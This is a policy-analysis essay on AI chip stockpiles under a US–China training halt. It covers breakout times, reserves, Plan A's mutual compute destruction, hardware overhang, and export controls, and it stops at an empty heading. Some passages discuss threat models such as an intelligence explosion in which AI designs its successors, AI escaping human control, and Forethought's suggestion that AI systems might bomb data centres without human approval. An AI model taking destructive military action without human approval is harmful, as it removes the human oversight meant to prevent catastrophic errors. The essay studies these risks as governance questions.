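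Better algorithms shorten breakout time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 116 days to train today would take 39 days on the same chips after one year and 13 after two. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts recent worldwide growth at 3.3 times a year. If the chip stock also grew at that rate, the 116 days would shrink to about 12 after one year and to little more than one after two.

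Both trends come from years without a halt, and a halt would probably slow them, since developers find better algorithms partly through large experiments. Scher and colleagues don't want to depend on that slowdown, so their draft also bans research that would advance general AI. But better algorithms don't change how long a side needs to cross a limit stated in FLOP.

### Keeping the chips or decommissioning them

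The most direct way to lengthen breakout time is to get rid of the chips. Scher and colleagues consider this as an objection to their own draft agreement, which lets chips remain in monitored data centres. A country that broke the agreement might use those chips to build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If the world decommissioned both the chips and the industry that makes them, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

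The proposal keeps the chips despite the breakout risk, so that people can go on using existing AI models and governments might sign. It is optimistic that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce the agreement, would be enough, but concedes that it may not have struck the best balance.

A million H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 33 minutes. Inspectors couldn't count on catching such a run partway through, so monitoring has to be in place before it starts, which is why the draft gives them continuous physical access to the chips. Building superintelligence would presumably take far longer than reaching this limit, but nobody knows how much longer, so nobody can calculate the breakout time that matters most to Scher and colleagues.

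Decommissioning has a weakness that they don't discuss, which is that a hidden stock gives a bigger advantage when everybody else has fewer chips. A side that concealed 20,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 run in about four months, and its rival would have no chips to respond with. The decade of safety also depends on closing the factories, because otherwise a country could replace its chips much sooner.

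### Whether a reserve steadies a halt

The case for letting each side keep a reserve of chips is that it works as insurance. A side that can restart its own training doesn't have to panic at every rumour about the other, and a would-be cheat knows it won't be alone at the frontier for long. Without a reserve, a government might refuse to join a halt.

A stockpile's value as insurance depends on how quickly its owner can react. Suppose both sides have the same number of H100s, and each would need 15 days to discover that the other had begun a 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run and to start its own. With 100,000 chips each, the cheat finishes on day 116 and the other side on day 131. With a million each, they finish on about day 12 and day 27. The cheat's lead is 15 days in both cases. But with the smaller stocks, the other side has about 100 days to threaten, bargain, impose sanctions or sabotage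 the run, while with the larger ones the cheat finishes before the other side has reacted.

Large reserves therefore ensure that the victim of a betrayal is only a short time behind, but they do little to prevent the betrayal. A lead of 15 days is worth very little if the forbidden model is only a better chatbot, but it might be decisive if the model can break into the other side's computer networks or greatly speed up the design of its own successor. Each side would then have a reason to move first, and the fear that the other was thinking the same way would give it another.

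*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this changes as a pause goes on. It starts with a follower six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would take 12 months to catch up. That is twice its lag, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

Gan then assumes that both sides keep the pause while their computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows only with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A follower that began to cheat after one year of pause would need 8.6 months to catch up with the leader, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7. Comparing the two sides' models would not reveal this change, because the models do not improve during the pause. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader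 but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months from the start of the pause. A chip purchase by the weaker side can therefore destabilize a halt by bringing its computing power closer to the leader's.

Gan also calculates when a government would gain from cheating. In the example, a government gets 2.5 from a pause that both sides keep, 3.2 from cheating without a response and 1.0 from an open race. If the other side catches the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. As the follower needs less time, keeping the chance that high takes more inspection, and the cost rises. After about 19 months, the cost of inspection exceeds what either side gains from the pause. If computing power doubles every three months instead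 of six, this happens after 11 months.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 19-month figure is not a forecast. The assumed doubling time of six months is close to the seven months Emberson reports for the world, though chip buying might slow once companies could no longer train frontier models. Monitoring that stops 32% of attempts would make cheating not worth the risk, but the other 68% would still succeed.

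The model also assumes that catching up with a paused leader counts as a victory. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that outperforms the best human experts. The first mover gains only if it can make use of a temporary lead.

Reserves may also be very unequal. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, by Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If each country could put the same fraction of its chips into one run, a run that took the United States 12 days would take China about 83. China's reserve would therefore give it little protection against an American breakout, and China would have a strong reason to buy more chips. An American reserve would protect the United States very well, but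 it would probably not reassure Chinese officials.

One compromise is to keep reserve chips in sealed crates. Judging by Finke's figures, either side would need at least four months to bring them into use if neither had empty data centres waiting. Each side would then have warning of a breakout and still have chips with which to respond. But crated chips protect a side only if its rival's other chips are under control. If the rival switched a million H100s from running a chatbot service to forbidden training, the other side's crated chips would come into use far too late.

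### Mutually assured compute destruction

A bolder proposal, the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, would let the stocks grow but give each side the means to destroy the other's. It is the recommended path in the scenario *AI 2040*. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, delay superintelligence until 2040, open all AI research to the public and deliberately enter what the plan calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

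Under the plan, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that each country's chips work only while they receive encrypted messages from the other country. If Chinese inspectors find that the Americans have broken the deal, China can stop the messages and destroy the American data centres, and the United States can do the same to China.

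*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives two reasons for letting chips accumulate. More computing power allows developers to choose safer but less efficient methods, and governments can guard chips far more easily than ideas. The data centres' locations are meant to let the deal end without bloodshed. Neither side could hold data centres so close to its rival, so it would destroy them itself as it left. Both would then fall back on "cold storage", agreed reserves of chips in proportion to what each side had before the deal. The same author cites an estimate that such a deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years, so these arrangements could easily be used.

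Forethought, a research organisation that sympathises with the plan's aims, doubts that either side would carry out the threat. China would refrain from destroying American data centres after an American violation because it would then lose its own, just as the United States refrains from attacking Russia because Russia would strike back. China could instead keep its data centres and join the race. The destruction would also leave China relatively weaker. In Forethought's figures, its computing power would fall from about half of America's to a tenth, because the cold-storage reserves reflect the old balance. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, the victim would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres.

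Forethought suggests that AI systems could carry out the bombing without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a software fault or false alarm could destroy much of two economies. Automating the bombing would also go against the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

Total computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, so a training run that took 12 days at the start would take less than three hours by the end. Even a response within a day would be too late to stop it. A cheat could also copy the finished model to a safe place before the missiles arrived, and the threat of a strike would not cover chips that nobody knew about. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing power, and estimates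 that an American one could do about as well. That would be 100,000 H100-equivalents if the world had 20 million.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, argues that an AI breakout would lack a clear signal. Radar can detect a missile launch, and both nuclear powers know it can, but the sign of an AI breakout might be experts disagreeing about what they are seeing. The essay also raises the concern that a government might use the power to destroy chips for unrelated reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' stocks. This is hard to reconcile with Forethought's claim that China would lose ground. China would lose computing power relative to the United States but might suffer less economic damage, and which mattered more would depend on its leaders' goals.

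The essay's main criticism is that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents shout, threaten and bargain until they agree on one. A co-author of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still considered the arrangement a significant improvement on the present. It may be an improvement, but that won't reassure a government about to put its data centres within reach of its rival's weapons.

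Forethought tentatively favours an alternative, which is to stop building chips and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. Secret projects can steal software more easily than hardware, and models that improve this way may be harder to oversee. But governments can always allow more chips later, whereas a government that has let companies build thousands of data centres will find it very hard to make them tear any down.

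## Hardware overhang: what a chip stock does when the halt ends

A halt can end without either side cheating if it expires, the two governments agree to lift it, or one of them gives notice and leaves. Companies could then train on all the chips that had piled up during the halt. A hardware overhang is computing power that builds up during a limit on training and that its owners can use all at once when the limit ends.

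According to AI Impacts' essay *Cruxes for overhang*, an overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and had permission, mainly by training with more computing power. The essay measures overhang in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a halt limited training to 10^27 FLOP and a developer had the chips for a run of 10^28, the overhang would be one order of magnitude. If the developer had the chips for a run four times the limit, the overhang would be 0.6 orders of magnitude, because 10^0.6 is about 4.

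### General and relative overhang

Suppose one side enters a halt with 7 units of computing power and the other with 1, roughly the ratio between the American and Chinese stocks. On Epoch AI's estimates, one such unit was about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The larger side stops buying, while the smaller one doubles its stock every year. The ratio falls from 7:1 to 3.5:1 after one year and to 1.75:1 after two. The smaller side has bought only three units to achieve this, and one more year at the same pace would put it ahead by 8 to 7. Other patterns of buying give different results:

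| Purchases over two years | Larger side | Smaller side | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 | 1 | 7:1 |
| Both sides double each year | 28 | 4 | 7:1 |
| Each side adds 3 units | 10 | 4 | 2.5:1 |
| Only the smaller side doubles each year | 7 | 4 | 1.75:1 |

If both sides can train with four times as much computing power as before, the overhang is general, and neither has gained on the other. If only the smaller side gets that fourfold increase, its extra 0.6 orders of magnitude are relative overhang, which shifts the balance. Equal purchases also shift the balance, because three more units quadruple the stock of a side that has one but add less than half to the stock of a side that has seven. A government that fears AI escaping human control would worry most about general overhang, while one that fears its rival would worry about relative overhang.

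In Gan's model of a pause, a follower whose chip stock quadruples relative to the leader's does its own research twice as fast relative to the leader. In a similar case, the follower's own research rises from 13% to 27% of the leader's speed, but it copies less from the leader, so its total speed at the start is the same. The time it needs to catch a paused leader falls from 12 months to 9.1, or from 5.7 months to 3.6 if the pause has already lasted two years. These figures describe a follower that cheats, but faster research would help it just as much in an open race after the halt.

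### The argument that a halt makes progress more sudden

Some people oppose a halt on safety grounds because of the general overhang. Chips keep getting better and more numerous while training stands still. When the halt ends, developers use them all, and AI soon reaches, or nearly reaches, the level it would have reached without the halt. Safety researchers and everyone else who has to adapt then have much less time with each new level of ability than they would have had under steady progress. AI Impacts thinks this follows only if the halt ends suddenly or developers find a way round it, and if progress can catch up with its old course.

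Forethought's criticism of Plan A calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors, would run if the deal failed. Under the plan, computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that ten times as much computing power would make the explosion about five times as fast. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would then run 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal, and if it failed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

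Software can pile up too. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms before the participating countries decide which are too dangerous to use. A side that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once.

### Whether chips would keep piling up

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. If the total computing power of all chips grew 2.5-fold a year during a halt, the general overhang would reach 0.8 orders of magnitude after two years and 1.2 after three.

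A halt would remove some of the demand behind this growth, but perhaps not much. Good public figures on how the world's AI chips divide between training and inference are hard to find, but we can estimate a rough upper limit on the share used for final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose the five best-resourced American developers, with less than half of the total, devote half their chips to research on stronger models, as Gan assumes for a leading developer. Suppose also that final training runs take 23% of that research computing power, the highest share that Denain and Wu found. The runs that a halt forbids would then use less than 6% of the world's AI computing power. A halt that also stopped large experiments would cut demand by more.

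The larger effect may come through expectations. Companies order chips partly because they expect next year's models to earn more than this year's. If a halt removed that prospect, they would have less reason to invest in chip design, factories and power supply, and fewer people would enter the field. Sceptics of the overhang argument rely heavily on this point. They add that chipmakers expanded cautiously even during the shortage of 2023, and would presumably be more cautious after losing some of their keenest customers. But chipmakers may have expanded slowly then only because factories take years to build.

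Customers would still buy inference during a halt on training. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Much of the industry's recent progress has therefore gone into making chips better at running models, which would remain just as useful during a halt.

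Chip supply would keep growing for a while even if demand weakened, because factories take years to build. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years and that building a new one takes four to five. Factories that companies had started before a halt would therefore keep opening during it.

A halt would leave an overhang even if chipmakers stopped expanding their factories. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, attributed a 1.35-fold yearly gain in computing power to better chips and a 1.65-fold gain to making more of them. In a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the computing power is less than a year old. If factories kept making the same number of chips for three years, and each year's chips were 1.35 times as powerful as the previous year's, that stock would grow 4.4-fold. If they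 made half as many, it would still grow 2.7-fold.

Those figures are far below the largest claims. One aggressive calculation for a three-year pause multiplies a 64-fold gain from three new generations of chips by 64 for better algorithms and 8 for bigger budgets, which gives a jump of about 32,000-fold. The chip gain requires each generation to provide four times as much computing power per dollar. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 provided about 2.3 times as much per dollar in late 2025 as the H100, released roughly three years earlier. The estimate of 64 for chips is therefore too high by a factor of nearly 30. The factor of 8 also requires budgets to keep growing for three years in which nobody could sell a better model.

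### How a stockpile ages

A stored H100 will perform as many operations a second in three years as it does today, so its value in H100-equivalents stays the same. But its share of a growing stock shrinks quickly. When a stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the last two years of purchases make up 84% of its computing power, even if no chip ever breaks. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* makes the same point about the world's stock. Epoch AI also finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to contribute less than half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction.

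This makes early stockpiling expensive. If computing power per dollar rises 2.3-fold in three years, it rises by about a third each year, and a buyer who waits two years gets about 1.7 times as much for the same money. A side that expected a long halt and had secure suppliers would do better to buy late. A side that buys early without needing the chips for inference probably expects a short halt or a loss of supply.

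Physical wear matters less than obsolescence, although data on wear are scarce. If 5% of chips failed each year, a stock would lose 14% in three years, which is small compared with the growth described above. Electricity is a better reason to retire old chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts but is a little over twice as fast, so it needs roughly a third less energy for the same work. A side short of power would run its newest chips first.

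A typical large data centre takes one to two years to build, so chips stored without one are hardly an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, which requires that developers could use them quickly. The largest training run a side could start as soon as a halt ended would depend more on its biggest well-connected site than on its national total of chips. Epoch AI finds that the record capacity for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI now ranks as the world's largest. If China had nothing bigger, it would start at a disadvantage of about 14:1 in a single large run, twice the gap between the national stocks.

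### Old rate or old trend

AI Impacts describes two simple models of what happens when training resumes. In one, progress continues at its old rate, so a two-year pause leaves AI permanently two years behind where it would have been. In the other, the level that developers could reach keeps rising during the pause, and they jump straight to it afterwards. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where. If someone in 2018 had had enough chips to train a model the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the result would probably have been much worse than GPT-4, because developers spent the intervening years learning how to prepare the data and run such large jobs.

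Chips alone would not restore the old trend. Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier training grew fivefold a year, which is twice the yearly multiple for chip sales. Developers can sustain that difference for a time by giving training a larger share of their chips. Two years of the old trend would make runs 25 times as large, while a chip stock that grew 2.5-fold a year would allow runs about six times as large. Measured in orders of magnitude, the restart would recover a little over half of the lost growth.

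Developers would also be short of experience. A 10^28 FLOP training run goes better if the team completed a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also leads to further progress, because better models help with research, bring in revenue, and attract investors and staff. A halt on training would interrupt some of these effects, though companies could still earn money from existing models.

Algorithms are harder to predict. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that new algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. In its model, progress in the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would take, slows in proportion to the growth of computing power. If computing power grows half as fast, the task length takes twice as long to double. By this reasoning, a halt that froze the computing power for experiments would leave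 few new algorithms to use when it ended. But a halt that covered only large runs would leave a growing chip stock free for small experiments, and algorithms could keep improving at close to their old pace. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems improve their own software without more chips.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out a partial catch-up. The scenario covers the period from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. A developer's research capacity doubles every year, as in the model of a pause between rivals, so the research it has accumulated by month *t* is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1, which comes to 1.83 at month 18. If the developer pauses for the first 12 months, its capacity has already doubled when it starts. It finishes when

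2^(t/12) − 2 = 1.83, so t ≈ 23 months.

After a 12-month pause, the developer needs 11 months to get from start to finish instead of 18, so the pause delays completion by only five months. If computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do now, instead of the model's fourfold, the developer would need about 13 months after the pause.

Chip purchases also matter more to a rival the further progress catches up after the halt. If each side resumed from its last model, whoever led before the halt would keep the lead. But if both could jump to the level their chips allowed, which side led afterward would depend largely on the chips each had bought during the halt.

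### Pauses in other technologies

Few other technologies show a catch-up after a pause. One search covered several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and 21 historical case studies. To count as a match, a graph had to show a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, and then rapid growth back to the trend. That growth also had to come from improvements in an important input, as chips are for AI.

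The closest match to a hardware overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause. The record rose very fast for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to its old trend. Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause had a technical cause, since one new generation needed three changes at once. American Prohibition was a ban that ended completely, but there is no good data on the cost of making alcohol before and after it.

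Catch-up might be rare for several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban all at once. Scientists who paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed it under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the pause. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, and it reduces demand for the input. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would make it perhaps ten times cheaper, but none expect it to reach the point where the 1960s trend would have put it by now.

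This is weaker evidence against an AI overhang than it seems, because governments have rarely stopped a technology while its main input kept improving for other customers. The one case with some catch-up growth is the land speed record, where jet engines did keep improving for other customers. If companies kept buying AI chips for inference, AI would resemble that case more than nuclear power. A halt between rivals could also end far more abruptly than a domestic regulation.

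Interwar navies are a disputed example of overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and aircraft carriers, while aircraft kept improving. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The United States entered the war in 1941 with seven large carriers, and its shipyards built more than a hundred carriers by the end of the war, most of them small. By one rough count, which values a small carrier at 30% of a large one, American carrier strength grew eightfold. Tonnage figures can't show whether the treaty's end caused this growth, because they mix warships with support vessels and may be wrong by a factor of two or more. The war is the better explanation, since the United States would have built a great many ships to fight Japan with or without a treaty. But if an AI halt collapsed in mistrust, a burst of emergency spending might also follow, adding to the chips already in stock.

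### Whether a sudden restart is worse than no halt

The main effect of a halt is to gain time, and overhang is a side effect. Sceptics of the overhang argument point out that a halt delays any dangerous AI that would otherwise have arrived during it, whatever happens later. An overhang reduces safety researchers' time with advanced models only if developers use it up faster than they would have passed through the dangerous stage without a halt. This happens in Gan's scenario, where 18 months of development shrink to 11. Researchers lose seven months of work alongside steadily improving models but gain a 12-month pause. Whether they are better off depends on how much they can learn from the older models.

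In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Gan finds that the early 12-month pause would cut it by nearly five percentage points even if nobody learned anything about safety, because the developer waits while its models are still fairly harmless and later spends less time with each of the dangerous ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. But the calculation assumes that moving from one level of ability to the next is equally dangerous at any speed. People who worry about overhang think moving faster is more dangerous, and if they are right, the benefit could disappear.

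Forethought argues that the harm from a chip stockpile depends on how dangerous AI would be without a halt. If an intelligence explosion were 99% likely to cause human extinction, a faster one could hardly make things worse. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, a large stockpile could do great harm. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that leftover chips could make a failed slowdown worse than none. It still favors a slowdown, putting the chance of a great future at 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown enforced by limits on computing power and 20% without one, though these are personal guesses.

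### Lifting a halt in steps

The simplest remedy is to raise the limit gradually. AI Impacts advises planning from the start for what follows a limit on training, ideally either this or safety audits of large runs.

The limit on training compute could rise quickly or slowly once a halt ends. After a two-year halt with chip stocks growing 2.5-fold a year, a side could train with about six times as much computing power as at the start. If the limit then rose fivefold a year, as frontier training compute did before the halt, and stocks kept growing at the same rate, the overhang would halve each year and take more than two and a half years to disappear. If the limit doubled every three months, the overhang would disappear in about a year, with three months to test models at each step. The slower schedule gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs the period in which a side could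 gain a lot by breaking the rules.

Another option is to limit the share of chips that a developer uses for research on stronger models. Gan shows that a developer that starts a year late can repeat its old pace of progress with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, because the total has quadrupled. If the total had grown 2.5-fold, it would need one-fifth. The developer could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research. Inspectors would find this share harder to check than the size of a training run, partly because safety research can look much like research on stronger models.

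Under a limit on the size of training runs, the side with more chips can run more experiments but can't train a larger model, as long as both sides have enough chips to reach the limit. If each side may instead use the same share of its chips, a side with seven times as many can do seven times as much computing. The weaker side would presumably prefer the limit on run size, and the stronger side the limit on shares.

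Neither schedule would survive if the halt collapsed because one side caught the other cheating, since the side that was cheated would want to use every chip it had. Stepwise limits work best when the halt expires or both sides agree to end it. They also give each side less reason to stockpile chips before the halt ends. If everyone knew the limit would vanish on a fixed date, each side would want its chips installed and linked by then. If the limit only doubled on that date, most of the extra chips would be useless for a larger run until later steps, when better ones would be on sale.

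## Open purchases and home-made chips: whom a freeze would favour

If a country enlarges its chip stock openly, by buying chips lawfully or making its own, its rival has nothing to uncover, and the two sides can argue only about whether the growth is acceptable. China currently buys Nvidia chips under American licence and makes its own, mostly at Huawei.

### Licensed sales to China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but since January 2026 it has considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 case by case. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, Nvidia imports the chips into the United States from their Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, pays a 25% tariff and then ships them to China. Washington has approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Each may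 buy up to 100,000 chips, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Ten full allowances would total a million H100-equivalents, about half of what China had at the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's estimates.

Beijing has let in far fewer. Its officials also decide case by case and require most of each allowance to stay outside the mainland. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Chinese companies want more, but the government wants to depend less on American technology. Reuters reported a year earlier that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use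 only Chinese AI chips.

Many of the remaining chips are apparently in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) puts the number at about 600,000, citing two people familiar with the matter. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At about $30,000 a chip, that would buy 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Kessler's testimony also implies that nearly all of the 600,000 arrived after mid-July. Nvidia may not have recorded most of them as sales, or the true number may be lower.

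If a halt began tomorrow, a freeze on new purchases might not cover these chips. Chinese companies could say they had ordered them earlier, and moving them to the mainland would need only Beijing's approval. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, Hong Kong can't power them, so for now they are similar to chips still in crates, which a halt could most easily tolerate. But in finished data centres on the mainland, 600,000 H200s could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 19 days. American negotiators would presumably want to count them in China's stock from the first day.

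On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without explaining why that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. Jensen Huang is now back in charge, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, expect American policy to keep tightening. Both parties in Congress want that. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman said that if advanced chips were going to China, the door "must be slammed shut", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting profits before national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

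### Chips that China makes

Washington can refuse to license H200 sales to China, but it has no such veto over chips that China designs and makes itself. Huawei's output is uncertain. In June 2025 Kessler estimated that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that it planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If Huawei meets that target, it will add the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, somewhat less than the reported stockpile in Hong Kong.

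Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, writes that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. He says Huawei's Ascend 950PR, three months old when he wrote, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. These ratios depend on which chips and number formats are compared. Measured in H100-equivalents, Nvidia's B200 is less than three times as powerful as Huawei's 910C. Huawei can make up part of the difference by linking more chips together, but this uses more electricity.

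China's factories lack extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and the Dutch government doesn't let it sell them to China. A Reuters investigation in December 2025, recounted by Brussels Report, found that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype. Reuters reported that the Chinese government aimed to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Some Chinese companies have instead designed chips for foreign factories to make. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, reports that a new American rule in November made that route harder too.

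During a halt, American officials would find China's own chip production much harder to track than licensed sales. H200 sales appear in licence applications, customs records and quarterly accounts, and officials see the application before the chips leave the country. An Ascend can go from a Chinese factory to a data centre in Inner Mongolia without any foreigner recording it. Chinese officials can track American chips more easily, because Nvidia and its biggest American customers are listed companies that publish their sales and spending. If home-made chips are to count as openly acquired, China would have to declare them.

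### Two paths to 2030

Rhodium Group estimates how both sources of chips could affect the balance of computing power by 2030. It compares what is installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

Its first scenario assumes that President Trump is willing to bargain with China over chip controls, and that Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. The second assumes that the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. The gap in 2027 is 6x in the first scenario and 12x in the second. For each scenario, Rhodium Group gives one result for weak expansion of Chinese chipmaking and one for strong expansion.

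| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looser controls | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict controls | 12x | 17x | 5x |

A training run that took the United States ten days in 2030 would take China 30 days if the United States had 3 times as much computing power, and 170 days if it had 17 times as much, assuming each side could put the same share of its computing power into the run. China would face the same 5x gap with strong chip production and strict American controls as with weak production and loose controls.

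If the American stock in 2030 is the same in every case, strict controls would cut the computing power available to Chinese firms by about 70% when Chinese production is weak, from a fifth of the American total to a seventeenth. With strong production, the cut would be 40%. American controls would therefore have less effect as Chinese factories improve, but the effect would still be substantial.

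Rhodium Group assumes that frontier training continues, but a halt might reduce the chip purchases of American companies more than those of a Chinese government that wants self-reliance. The looser scenario includes chips that China rents from American companies. Washington could cut off that access if the halt collapsed, so the 3x figure probably overstates what China could use in a breakout.

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls.

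### What a freeze would lock in

If the two governments added a chip freeze to their halt, neither could buy or make chips except to replace worn-out ones. A 7:1 ratio between their chip stocks on the first day would therefore stay the same.

Chinese officials would object that a halt preserves the American lead in models and that a freeze would preserve the lead in chips as well. The 7:1 ratio in computing power also partly reflects American export controls, so China would be accepting as permanent a gap that the United States had deliberately widened. A freeze would also restrict the use of chatbots and software agents, which the halt allows. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so at 7:1 there is nearly 30 times as much computing power for each American as for each person in China, and Chinese companies would have to ration these services much more tightly than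 American ones.

The American argument for a freeze is that China could otherwise catch up during the halt. The United States would no longer be extending its lead in models, while China would still be closing the gap in chips. If that gap fell from 7x to 3x, the time China would need to finish a forbidden model, relative to the United States, would fall by more than half. China would also start the race after the halt in a much stronger position. American companies would give up a lot under a freeze too, since they buy most of the world's AI chips. A freeze would stop both countries' breakout times from shrinking.

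Both arguments assume that the gap would have narrowed without a freeze. It narrows in three of Rhodium Group's four cases, so a freeze in 2027 would favour the United States in those cases. In the fourth, which combines strict controls with weak Chinese production, the gap widens from 12x to 17x, so the same freeze would protect China from falling further behind.

This makes a freeze hard to negotiate even if both governments want one in principle. Chinese leaders who trust their chipmakers expect the gap to shrink, while American officials who trust their export controls expect it to grow, so both would rather wait. A freeze would be easier to agree on if both sides were less confident, but Rhodium Group observes that each camp in the present dispute is convinced of its own course and discounts the downsides.

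How much this matters depends partly on what happens when AI systems can build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group calls the fundamental question whether this would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. If the lead would be decisive, a government at 3x would be in a far better position after the halt than one at 7x, and both sides would fight hard over the terms of a freeze. If the effects are gradual, a country that enters the race with fewer chips can still buy more later.

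A narrower freeze, covering only sales from one country to the other, would be easier to check but much less fair. Nvidia could keep supplying American companies, while China would have only its own production. This is close to Rhodium Group's strict scenario, and Washington can already impose most of it alone. If American officials think H200 sales let China catch up during a halt, they can stop them. But they can't stop Huawei's production on their own, so a negotiated freeze would help them most by limiting that. Beijing would presumably ask for limits on American purchases in return.

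### Amodei's request and the Chinese reply

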